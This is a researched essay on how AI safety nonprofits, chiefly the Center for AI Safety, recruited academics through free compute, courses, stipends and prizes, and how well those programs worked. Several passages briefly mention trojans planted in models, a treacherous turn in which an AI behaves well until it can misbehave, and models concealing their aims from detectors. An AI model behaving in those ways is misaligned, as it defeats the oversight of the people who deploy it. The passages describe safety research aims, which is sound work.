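# Free compute, courses and prizes offered to academics by AI safety nonprofits

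## What academic machine-learning researchers need, and what a nonprofit can offer them

Starting in 2022, AI safety nonprofits offered university researchers free compute, course materials, study stipends, and prizes for papers, benchmarks and competition entries. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran most of these programs. Its donors hoped the offers would draw mainstream machine-learning researchers into safety work. The offers may instead have gone mostly to people already working on safety, and we can't tell which happened from the number of researchers who accepted.

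### AI safety, its donors and CAIS

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. CAIS used the label ML safety with academics, for research on making machine-learning systems robust to unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring them, aligning them with human intentions and deploying them safely. Some people in the field, and several of its largest donors, worry most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Researchers can do ML safety work without sharing that worry, for example by studying why image classifiers fail in fog.

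Much of the money came from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members look for the causes where a dollar does the most good and who made AI risk a priority. The main one for CAIS was Open Philanthropy, which works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. A grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, lists $5,160,000 for CAIS in November 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $4,025,729 in April 2023 and added an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 in October 2023, enough for about one year of operations. The three grants total about $11 million. All were for general support, so they can't be used to work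 out what any single program cost. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, later began funding academic safety research.

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022, the year Hendrycks finished his doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Hendrycks directs the organization and its research. In May 2023 CAIS published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which it says more than 700 researchers and public figures have signed. Besides doing research and advocacy, CAIS pays for field-building, which is meant to increase the number or quality of people who work on a subject rather than to fund a particular piece of research. *CAIS Field Building* lists the aims of supporting researchers already in the field and lowering the barriers for newcomers. This is a generous standard, since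 helping either group would count as success.

### How academic machine learning rewards its researchers

A professor of machine learning runs a small group of PhD students, guides their choice of topics and raises the money to pay them. The papers that count for careers mostly go to a few large annual conferences rather than to journals, as in other sciences. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, about three reviewers read each submission, and a senior researcher who serves as area chair weighs their scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%. Acceptance matters as a credential. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a post on the blog argmin that is hostile to the system, describes the output as "papers acceptable to go on one's CV".

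The credential is also noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). A student who needs a few acceptances to graduate already depends a good deal on luck. Moving to an unfamiliar topic makes acceptance even less certain, because she gives up her working code and her knowledge of what reviewers in her area expect. Any subsidy meant to change her topic has to outweigh that added risk.

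Roughly 3% of NeurIPS submissions go beyond plain acceptance and become "spotlights" or talks, and a handful of papers win awards. Workshops, which are one-day themed events attached to the conference, rank below the main program and have lighter review. The 2025 conference had 63 workshops and 19 competitions across its two sites (NeurIPS, 2025). Outsiders can propose either, which gives a nonprofit a way to put its own theme and prizes under the name of a conference that academics already respect.

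Researchers also want citations, and one reliable way to earn them is to publish a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets others compare systems. Everyone who reports a score cites it. Benchmarks also influence what other researchers try, since a higher score is easy to defend to reviewers. *Position* (2024), which calls for publishing negative results, argues that reviewers overvalue such gains and that this makes publication depend on access to computing resources.

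*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that students in natural language processing were markedly more likely to publish their first papers at the specialist language conferences if their advisers published mainly there. Where students publish is only a rough guide to what they work on, but the finding suggests that a donor who persuades one professor may also attract several of her students. Newer students, however, drifted toward the general machine-learning conferences whatever their advisers had done. This is a caution for donors, because researchers also move with their field when nobody pays them to.

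### What GPUs cost, and what a grant costs

Most machine-learning experiments run on GPUs, processors originally built for graphics that also do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Compute, the processing power a project needs, is usually counted in GPU-hours. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the compute they had. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two to three days for an available GPU. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so academics unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to respond. Still, an earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), also found limited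 access, with 62% of respondents able to use fewer than eight GPUs.

How much that matters depends on the experiment. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s, a common data-center GPU, could train Pythia-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters, in 18 days, and a version about seven times larger in 170 days. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), a commercial tracker of listed prices, puts the median A100 at $1.94 an hour in November 2026. At that price, renting the cards for the 18-day run would cost about $3,350, whereas a machine with four A100s cost $85,000 in 2024. Many professors could presumably find $3,350, but a group with no cloud budget has to find it again for every failed run.

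Some evidence suggests that a lack of compute does not hold back every researcher. Accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, used a median of four GPUs, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). The typical academic also has four. Perhaps four GPUs are enough for good work, or perhaps researchers choose questions that four GPUs can answer. Data on accepted papers can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out projects abandoned for lack of hardware. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports the second explanation, since teams made up only of academics became rarer in compute-intensive topics as the gap with industry widened. It proposes publicly funded compute, with priority for interpretability (the study of how models work inside), safety and security.

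Academics can also get free GPUs from sources other than nonprofits. Universities run shared clusters, and some companies let collaborators use theirs, although *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes that researchers cannot always publish the results. The American government's pilot of a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Without a nonprofit's GPUs, researchers may therefore be able to do the same project elsewhere after a longer wait.

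Academics usually pay for all this with research grants, which have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation, a main source of American academic funding, made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, and that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. At that rate a professor should expect to write about five proposals for each award. Each proposal needs a budget, a data plan and often a team of collaborators, and nobody reimburses the time spent on those that fail. Winners then owe reports and compliance paperwork. Universities also often treat grants as a sign of excellence when they decide on promotion, so faculty "may reasonably pursue what is fundable". Allen and Taufer raise this last point as a concern to investigate, based partly on their own experience, and have not measured it. If they are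 right, professors do change topics for money, which is encouraging for a donor who wants to promote a topic. Because grant proposals take so much work, a donor with a short form and a quick answer also offers something valuable besides the GPUs.

### The offers as economic instruments

CAIS's programs included a GPU cluster, an online course in ML safety, a guided version of the course with a small stipend, $2,000 scholarships for students who had found a research mentor, and prizes at conferences. Each addresses a different obstacle for researchers, and none fully replaces a grant.

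| Offer | When it arrives | What it covers | Who bears the loss if the research fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Before the work | Salaries, equipment, travel | Mostly the funder |
| Free compute | During the work | GPU time only | The funder loses GPU-hours, the researcher months |
| Course or paid study | Before there is a project | Learning | No research yet to fail |
| Prize | After the work | Anything the winner likes | The entrant |

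Free compute can lead a researcher to take on a safety project when they have a student, an idea and the time, and lack only the hardware. It does not help a professor who cannot pay the student. A grant can pay a student for several years, so it is better at moving someone to a new subject, but it costs much more per person reached. Compute gives the donor more control, because it cannot be spent on travel or salaries and the donor can see which jobs run. That control is limited, though, since a group that moves its safety experiments to the donor's machines frees its own machines for other work.

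A course makes it easier to learn what the open problems are and which methods people have tried. Students need to learn this only once. A course probably helps people who have not yet chosen a subject the most, and professors the least, since a professor could read the papers herself in a week or two if she had the time. A stipend or scholarship pays for time as well as the material. Most people who take a course never do research in its subject, so the cost per researcher can be far higher than the cost per student.

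With a prize, the donor pays only for finished work and does not have to guess in advance who will do it well, but the entrants take on the risk. If one entrant in twenty wins $20,000, entering is worth $1,000 on average, which would not pay for months of a PhD student's time. A prize of that size therefore mainly attracts people who could publish the work anyway and who already have a salary or stipend. They may value the status more than the cash, since a best-paper award at a well-known conference stays on a CV permanently. Such an award also costs the donor little. However, researchers can enter a nearly finished paper for a best-paper award, whereas a competition built around a new task requires new work.

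### Switching, expansion and relabelling

A subsidy of this kind can lead researchers to switch to safety from another topic, to expand the safety work they already do, or to apply the safety label to work they would have done anyway.

Suppose a professor has four PhD students. Two study the robustness of image classifiers to blurred or noisy photographs, and two work on faster image generators. Without outside support, the group would write two papers on each subject next year. A nonprofit gives her eight A100s for 90 days, worth about $33,500 at the median rental price, for research on robustness, and asks her to thank it in every paper that uses them.

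If she switches, one of the generator students joins the robustness project, and the group writes three robustness papers and one on generators. If she expands, the students keep their current projects, but the robustness pair can test many more models and writes a third paper from the results. If she relabels, the pair uses the free compute to run the experiments it had planned for the campus cluster and writes the same two papers, with a paragraph about AI safety added to each introduction. The generator students then have a shorter wait for the campus cluster.

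| What happens | Robustness papers | Generator papers | Papers that thank the donor | Extra robustness papers the donor caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Expansion | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Relabelling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The donor sees three papers that thank it after switching, three after expansion and two after relabelling, but the true gain is one paper from switching, one from expansion and none from relabelling. In the first year, switching and expansion look equally good to someone who only wants more safety research. Switching may add more later, because the student who switched may train students of her own, whereas expansion stops helping once the people already on the topic have all the GPUs they can use. Relabelling may still do some good, since a professor who writes the word "safety" in her introduction may start to read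 the safety literature or attract students who care about it. But a donor should know if its $33,500 bought only a paragraph.

### What would tell them apart

A donor needs to know what the same people would have done without the program. The best way to estimate this would be to hold a lottery among applicants of similar merit and compare what the winners and losers publish. Failing that, a funder can compare the applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it. In the NeurIPS experiments, selection near the threshold was largely luck, which gives some reason to think these two groups would be similar enough to compare.

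Each effect would then show up differently. Switching would appear as a change in the subjects a person publishes on, larger among recipients than among those who missed out, and it should persist after the free GPUs end. Expansion would appear as more papers, or bigger experiments, on the subjects a person already studied. Detecting relabelling requires reading the papers, because the datasets and methods carry on from earlier work and only the title, abstract and introduction have changed. Asking recipients what they would have done otherwise is easier and worth doing, but people who hope for another year of free GPUs have a reason to say that the first year was decisive.

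Paper counts cannot show this, partly because the whole field was growing. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, so the number of safety papers at the conference would have had to more than triple just to keep the same share. A rising share would be better evidence, but relabelling also raises it, as does any outside event that makes safety more interesting to work on.

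Counts of new entrants have a similar flaw. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of publishing authors. New authors were therefore arriving in every topic, and a first safety paper by a first-year PhD student doesn't show that anyone switched topics. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* lists 170 research papers from its programs, 300 students trained in technical AI safety and more than 500 machine-learning researchers at its events. A program that only helped people already committed to safety could have produced the same numbers.

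## The argument for recruiting mainstream researchers, 2021 to 2022

Before CAIS began making its offers, Dan Hendrycks published the reasoning behind them, once for academics and once for people worried about existential risk. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, gave machine-learning researchers a list of problems to work on. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that explained how the machine-learning field works and how a small group might change what its researchers study.

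### A list of problems for academics

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted ML safety problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. A robust self-driving car, for example, should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring includes searching for trojans, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a trigger is present. An attacker could plant one in a face-recognition lock so that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Alignment is hard because a model can do well on a stand-in for the goal without achieving the goal. One program got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way and hitting other boats. Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the computers and institutions around AI systems, for instance by finding security holes in software.

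"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argued in 2021 that safety research should start while AI systems were still fairly weak. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in development. Flaws in safety methods can also take years to find. A 19th-century proof of the four color theorem, which concerns coloring maps, passed peer review and stood for years before its flaw was discovered. The paper did not expect companies to do the work unprompted, since competitors want to cut costs and reach the market first. A large research community could reduce the cost of safety methods before companies needed them, and regulators could then require methods that already worked. The paper's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute expressed a strong wish to see the community grow.

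A reader could accept all of this without thinking that AI might kill everyone, as Hendrycks intended. When the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, covered the paper, he explained there that he and his coauthors had avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work) so as not to alienate readers. They had also left x-risk implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He wrote that most academics would not consider research that concerned only AGI, so he would try to appeal to them with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. Hendrycks and Woodside confirmed this on the Forum in 2022, adding that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of x-risk.

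I think it was reasonable for the paper to leave this argument out, since a researcher who finds a better way to detect trojans helps just as much whatever her motives are. But the omission makes the recruitment harder to evaluate, because no reader could be persuaded by an argument that wasn't in the paper, and some readers were already publishing on the problems it listed.

### One third of the field

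In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety problems. He thought these problems needed thousands of researchers, more than the small EA community could supply. *Pragmatic AI Safety* set the goal at more than 30% of all ML research. Hendrycks counted by hand and found that about 2% of NeurIPS 2021 papers related to safety, so the share would have to rise more than fifteenfold.

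Hendrycks's starting figure depends on what he counted as safety research. He and his colleagues rated each of their problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, got one dot for neglectedness, a rating they reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. A topic that popular could easily fill 2% of a conference by itself, so he would probably have started from a higher figure if he had counted every paper on it. They added that some parts of the topic, such as defending against unforeseen attacks, were still fairly neglected. The one-third target needs a fixed definition of safety research, because relabelling papers could otherwise bring the field much closer to it.

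### Why scores come first

Hendrycks and Woodside's plan for growth began with measurement, because they concluded that the first step on any new problem is to define a good metric for it. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems, trains neural networks with many layers. Its practitioners have little theory for predicting which changes will help, so they try many and keep those that improve a metric. A good metric is easy to compute, so a student can check it after every change, and objective, so strangers can compare their methods. Human judges are slower and less consistent, and a university lab often needs an ethics board's approval to use them.

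Their example was ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Few researchers care whether a computer can recognize cats, but techniques that raised ImageNet scores often helped with text and speech too. A safety problem would need a similar small version, easy enough for a student to work on and close enough to the real danger for progress to carry over. Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested one in 2021, a competition in which some researchers hide trojans in models and others try to find them.

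The doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that methods that work on the small problem will also work on the large one. Computer scientists could confirm that ImageNet was a good guide by trying the same techniques elsewhere and seeing them work, but in 2022 nobody could run the same check for trojans. A detector that finds behaviors researchers planted might fail on a model that had learned, during ordinary training, to conceal its aims.

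### What outlasts a change of methods

Machine-learning methods go out of date quickly. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, almost all language-processing techniques from before BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, had become irrelevant by 2022, and AlexNet had done much the same to computer vision in 2012. Someone who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still in use in 2022. But they could have built a dataset, or persuaded a few colleagues to work on safety, so that more professors could train students in it by 2022. Datasets, research communities and attitudes to safety survive changes in method, so a donor who can't predict the next method should fund those.

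This is their best argument for funding field-building rather than particular research, and I find it mostly convincing. But it fits awkwardly with another claim in the same series, that researchers transfer badly from one set of methods to the next. When most of the field moved to deep learning, most of its previous leaders did not stand out afterward, because their skills in mathematics and statistics mattered less. On this view, a recruit remains useful as a teacher and colleague after such a change, but perhaps not as a top researcher. Datasets also become less useful over time. Scores on SQuAD, a well-known question-answering test, levelled off in 2019. A donor who accepts the argument should therefore prefer younger recruits and expect to pay for new benchmarks every few years.

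### How unequal research impact is

Hendrycks and Woodside counted citations at 12 leading conferences to show how much of the field's influence belongs to a few people.

| Group | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of papers from 2016 | 30.4% |
| Top 1% of papers from 2016 | 52.7% |
| Bottom 50% of papers from 2016 | 2.8% |
| Top 0.1% of researchers, first-author papers 2016 to 2020 | 13.6% |
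| Top 1% of researchers, first-author papers 2016 to 2020 | 35.5% |

One of the 26,381 researchers in the group, Kaiming He, who led the work on a very widely used design for image networks, had 3.5% of the citations. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that most researchers have practically no impact, so anyone who wants to influence the field should pay most attention to the few who have already shown they can have a large impact.

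They acknowledged that citations measure influence on other researchers, which differs from value. Some of the inequality is also luck that compounds. A student with one successful paper gets better collaborators, more compute and more readers for the next one, whether or not she is a better researcher. Still, among people who had published their first lead-author paper in 2015, they found a correlation of 0.55, on a logarithmic scale, between citations for papers from 2016 and 2017 and citations for papers from 2018 to 2020. The early record therefore accounts for about 30% of the later variation (0.55 squared). So a donor can learn something from a young researcher's record, but will often guess wrong.

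### Ideas, money and prestige

According to Hendrycks and Woodside, strong academics choose problems more because they are interesting than because they are useful, and they prefer problems where a clever idea can beat a bigger budget. Computer vision had stayed so large partly because a competent student could still improve an image classifier by tinkering. In language research, more of the progress came from training larger models, which few universities could afford. A new safety problem should suit academics for the same reason vision did, since nobody has tried the obvious things yet.

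If that is right, it weakens the case for free GPUs, because the four that a typical academic already has may be enough for a problem where progress depends on ideas. But in the same series, Hendrycks and Woodside also treated a researcher's success as the product of several factors, including time, drive, collaborators, judgment and GPUs, so a severe shortage of GPUs can cancel out strength in the others.

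They were skeptical that money alone could move the best people. The three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, all still held university posts, although companies would have paid for more of their time. Students are easier to influence because they usually work on whatever their adviser has grants for. By their estimate, a PhD student in the United States cost roughly $100,000 a year, and the median National Science Foundation grant in computer science was around $500,000. Companies usually gave professors $50,000 or $100,000, enough for one student for a year at most. Much of the remaining money came from military research grants that restricted what students could study, so a donor who set fewer conditions might be welcome even with a smaller sum.

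Safety also had a poor reputation in machine learning. Hendrycks and Woodside called "safety" and "value alignment" toxic words among researchers, many of whom regarded talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They partly blamed the safety community, whose members had complained about the field more than they had contributed to it. Work on reliability and adversarial robustness, by contrast, was respected. They said these claims came mainly from Hendrycks's own experience, since nobody had recently surveyed researchers' views on safety.

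Their remedy was to give people well-defined tasks, along with funding, workshops and prizes, before trying to make safety a norm for everybody. They recommended prizes even though they thought best-paper awards "mean very little" as a sign of a paper's long-term influence. A prize can attract entrants even if the judges pick the wrong winner, and they needed ambitious students to see safety as a subject in which one could win prizes.

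### Objections from inside the safety field

Some safety researchers worried that rapid growth would dilute the field with people who did not care about existential risk. Hendrycks replied in the Alignment Newsletter that making systems safe would take many small improvements, too many for a few researchers "with the purest intentions" to produce. He wanted the alignment community to welcome very capable people who didn't post on its forums or subscribe to effective altruism, and to stop sneering at work that also helped with near-term problems.

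Hendrycks and Woodside conceded part of the objection in *Pragmatic AI Safety*. When a project's link to x-risk is indirect and the people doing it don't care about x-risk, the work can drift away from its original purpose. Researchers and grantmakers who did care would have to maintain the field and check that the work stayed relevant. I think this concession is larger than they made it sound. This supervision is feasible for a few hundred researchers, but if a third of the field worked on safety, a small group of funders could read only a fraction of the papers. CAIS's later workshop prizes for papers that analyzed their own bearing on x-risk can be seen as an attempt to get authors to do some of the checking themselves.

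Critics also worried that safety research might speed up AI development. A model that understands the world better may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it is also more capable in general. Hendrycks and Woodside shared this worry and said that safety research that advances capabilities is not safe to spread through a broader community. They asked researchers to show with measurements that a new method raised a safety score without raising general ability.

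Hendrycks and Woodside then applied this test to each research area. They recommended work on honesty, which means a model asserts only what it believes, over work on truthfulness, which also requires the model to be right and so rewards making it more knowledgeable. They were also wary of training models to produce whatever people prefer, because people prefer smarter models. They acknowledged that honesty research carries some risk too, since a technique for detecting lies might also extract hidden knowledge that makes a model more useful.

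Academic incentives work against this rule. Reviewers usually welcome a method that makes a model both safer and more accurate, and a professor with no interest in x-risk has no reason to leave out the accuracy gain. Recruiting her with interesting problems alone does not teach her the rule. Hendrycks later worked on a study of safetywashing that found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

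Other critics thought the approach neglected conceptual problems, such as what it would mean for a system far more intelligent than people to have the right goals. Hendrycks and Woodside thought much of the older theoretical work was too vague for many people to contribute to. They wanted researchers to work on questions that were just becoming clear enough to measure. They said their approach should complement the older ones, and argued that the field should pursue several approaches because nobody knew which would succeed.

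One commenter answered that investors diversify to reduce variance and accept somewhat lower expected returns, whereas anyone trying to prevent extinction should maximize the expected reduction in risk. They still leaned toward a mixed portfolio because of what the field could learn from it. Another commenter made a point that seems to me more serious. Engineers make complicated systems safe by trying things and fixing what goes wrong, which doesn't work if the first serious failure kills everybody. Hendrycks and Woodside's best answer, elsewhere in the series, was that errors are inevitable but need not escalate, so going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe is still worth a lot. That depends on whether a very capable system would seek out and exploit the remaining errors, which experiments on weaker models can't settle.

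The ratings in the 2021 paper suggest that recruiting this way neglects conceptual problems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave value clarification, the use of AI to work through unresolved moral questions, three dots for neglectedness and one for tractability. They also advised that newcomers might do more good on popular problems that were ready to work on. A year later, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that nobody was working on value clarification.

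### Do open offers reach the people who matter?

If a few researchers account for most of the impact, a free course or an open competition seems a strange way to recruit. The top 1% of the 26,381 researchers, about 264 people, have 35.5% of the citations, so on average each has about 54 times as many as a researcher outside that group. If all 300 of the students CAIS counts as trained became average researchers in the other 99%, they would together match five or six top researchers by this rough measure. Even this is generous, since many of them won't go into research.

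Open offers probably won't recruit those five or six directly. By Hendrycks and Woodside's account, top researchers are opinionated and hard to recruit with money, and they have little use for an introductory course. A benchmark is more likely to attract them, because a strong researcher can use one without applying for anything and gets a publishable result if her method does well. Free compute could also attract some of them, if the donor allocates it by track record and their universities are short of GPUs.

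The case for open offers has to rest on students who are not yet prominent. Some of them will be the top researchers of the 2030s, but admissions committees are poor at telling which, because applicants have little research to judge. If each of 300 students has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, we should expect three to get there, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. Early help also compounds, as early luck does. But a program with these odds is hard to evaluate, since its value might depend on three careers that take ten years to develop, while the numbers it reports would come almost entirely from the other 297 students.

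The three would also count only if the program changed what they worked on, and a future star who signs up for a course in ML safety may have been planning to work on safety anyway. Hendrycks, for example, went into AI to reduce x-risk, on the advice of someone who later worked at Open Philanthropy. He made that choice before he started his PhD, years before he wrote the 2021 paper on an Open Philanthropy fellowship. The fellowship may well have let him do more safety research, but it wasn't why he chose the subject.

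## Courses and paid study, from 2022

In 2022 CAIS released a course called Introduction to ML Safety, one of its first offers. Hendrycks worked on it for eight months, and CAIS put the lectures, readings and assignments online for anyone to use without applying. That summer CAIS also ran ML Safety Scholars, which paid undergraduates up to $4,500 to study the course and the machine learning they needed to follow it.

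### The ML safety course

In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that beginners could already find a good conceptual introduction to AI safety, but nothing on empirical research with the lectures, readings and assignments of a university course. Most existing materials also assumed that readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk, which CAIS didn't think was a safe assumption for machine-learning researchers. CAIS hoped that researchers who wanted to do relevant work would take the course by default, that undergraduates would use it to get started, and that some professors would teach it.

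The course has seven units and 23 lectures, two of which Hendrycks had not finished at the time of release.

| Unit | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | 1 written, 1 programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans (extreme, unprecedented events) | 1 written |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | 1 written, 1 programming |
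| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; emergent behavior | 1 written, 2 programming |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (unfinished); machine ethics | 1 written, 1 programming |
| Systemic safety | Better decision-making; cyberdefense; cooperative AI | None listed |
| Existential risk | Overview; possible hazards; balance of safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution (unfinished); review | 1 final reflection |

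The hazard analysis unit is based on safety engineering for cars, planes and software. Students learn to split a risk into a hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it. In a flood, the hazard is the rising river, the exposure is a house's position on the bank, and the vulnerability is the house's thin walls.

Academics already published on many of the subjects in the robustness and monitoring units, but CAIS also taught them as ways to address risks from more capable AI. Certified robustness, which provides mathematical guarantees about how a network will behave on new inputs, might one day rule out dangerous behavior in a very capable system. CAIS was interested in trojan detection mainly because it might help detect a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. Students try such methods in programming assignments, including one in which they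 use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics.

Unlike the 2021 paper, the course discusses existential risk openly. Most of that discussion comes in the last unit, after students have seen why trojans and adversarial attacks are interesting problems. That unit also teaches Hendrycks and Woodside's rule against advancing general capability. The final assignment encourages students to judge the arguments for themselves.

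This order makes sense for a skeptical researcher, but beginners may not see why the earlier units matter. Some early readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, complained that the course opened with broad arguments and gave few concrete examples of how things could go wrong. They also found the boundaries between the four research areas unclear.

CAIS left out research that had no empirical machine-learning component. This excluded much of the conceptual work that critics of Hendrycks's approach thought he neglected. The lecture on making models less inclined to seek power was late because there was very little empirical research on the topic to teach.

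### ML Safety Scholars

Woodside managed ML Safety Scholars and published a long report on it afterward. The program was fully online and began in June 2022. Anyone who would be an undergraduate that autumn could apply, including students just leaving high school. Applicants had to be able to program and know differential calculus and either linear algebra or basic statistics, but they did not need to know machine learning.

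CAIS planned a nine-week course. Students would spend two weeks on machine learning with public lectures from MIT, three on deep learning with material mostly from the University of Michigan, and three on Hendrycks's safety course. The last week was for an optional final project. Each week covered about three weeks of university lectures, and CAIS expected this to take 30 to 40 hours.

In practice the program took ten weeks. Deep learning was harder than expected, and Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three, so a donor funding beginners to study safety full time would mostly be paying for prerequisites. He recommended dropping the general machine-learning unit.

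Students could attend talks by researchers and funders, including Victoria Krakovna and Holden Karnofsky, and 16 office hours a week with teaching assistants. They also read papers and wrote up a strength and a weakness of each, which was one of the most popular parts of the program. The discussion sections worked less well because there were too few assistants to lead every group and some students kept their cameras off.

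More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The application form asked whether applicants were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many who ticked yes thought this was an exaggeration. CAIS eventually let everyone skip two assignments, and about six of the graduates probably would not have finished in time otherwise.

Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high as men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. A conventional 95% interval would be roughly 1.7 to 18, so women probably left at a higher rate, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. They more often cited other commitments, or personal, family or health reasons. Woodside regretted being slow to grant extensions and not following up more with students who fell behind.

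He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, almost a fifth of those admitted. This surprised him because he had assumed that people involved in EA would not cheat. He found no significant relationship between plagiarism and an EA background. Students who struggled with the assignments copied more often, and the stipend probably made the problem worse. At least two students seemed to have enrolled only to copy every assignment and collect the stipend. CAIS expelled them and did not pay them.

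The stipend came to $500 a week, or about $12.50 to $17 an hour at the expected pace. Students who skipped the final project got $500 less. Woodside kept the stipend fairly low so that students who could already do research would not be tempted to take a course instead. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, and only five said money was their main motive.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the program's budget as $330,000, or about $5,200 per graduate. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, paid for it.

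### What the exit survey measured

All 63 graduates answered an anonymous exit survey, because CAIS paid the final stipend only after they confirmed on a separate form that they had completed the survey. Forty-four said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it less important.

Students were paid for finishing the survey, whatever their answers, so they had little reason to flatter CAIS. But the survey left out the 41 students who dropped out. If none of them had changed their minds, the program would have made AI safety more important to 42% of the students who started, compared with 70% of those who graduated. Students who found the subject unconvincing may have been more likely to leave.

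The survey also did not compare answers from before and after the program. Graduates had to recall their earlier views at the end of ten weeks in which they had read few counterarguments. Woodside wrote that if he ran the program again he would add more, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace.

Some graduates came away less keen to do safety research themselves. Woodside did not think this was necessarily bad, because many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them. Finding this out in one summer takes much less time than finding it out in the second year of a PhD.

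He said the real test would be a later survey of what the graduates were doing, which he planned to run the following spring. CAIS does not appear to have published one. CAIS rejected about 350 applicants, and could have compared the strongest of them with the students who narrowly got in. A survey would be more useful now than in 2023, since the youngest graduates would be finishing their degrees in 2026 and the oldest could be halfway through a PhD.

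### Who enrolled

CAIS advertised ML Safety Scholars on the EA Forum and LessWrong, through an online EA program and to various EA groups. Other applicants heard about it by word of mouth. According to Woodside, only a small group of the students he admitted had no background in EA. Most of the rest had probably heard the argument for existential risk before they applied.

The results are therefore evidence about training sympathetic undergraduates, but provide almost none about whether a course can persuade a computer vision professor to change subject. Undergraduates have no research topic to switch from, so the program could at most make a safety career more likely or bring it forward. One graduate thought it had accelerated their knowledge of AI safety by at least a year, and another was planning a reading group at their university. These are real benefits, but helping someone enter the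 field a year earlier is much less valuable than gaining a researcher who would not otherwise have joined.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had discontinued the program by 2023, when it used its own model to estimate that the program had a low return per dollar. CAIS replaced it with an eight-week, part-time version of Introduction to ML Safety. The first run, in autumn 2022, took about five hours a week and required participants to know deep learning already. CAIS paid $1,000 to participants who completed the course and were eligible to work in the United States, and about $30 an hour to facilitators, who led the weekly discussions. Non-students could also apply.

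The course was much cheaper because it required participants to know deep learning already. They did about 40 hours of work, all of it on safety. ML Safety Scholars gave students perhaps 60 to 80 hours on safety at the advertised pace, but its stipend was more than four times as large.

The shorter course also suited working researchers better, but CAIS still looked for participants in the same places. It announced the autumn run and a later summer run on the EA Forum, and the main effective altruism website listed *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*. CAIS offered the course largely to people who took existential risk seriously, though it had designed it for people who might not.

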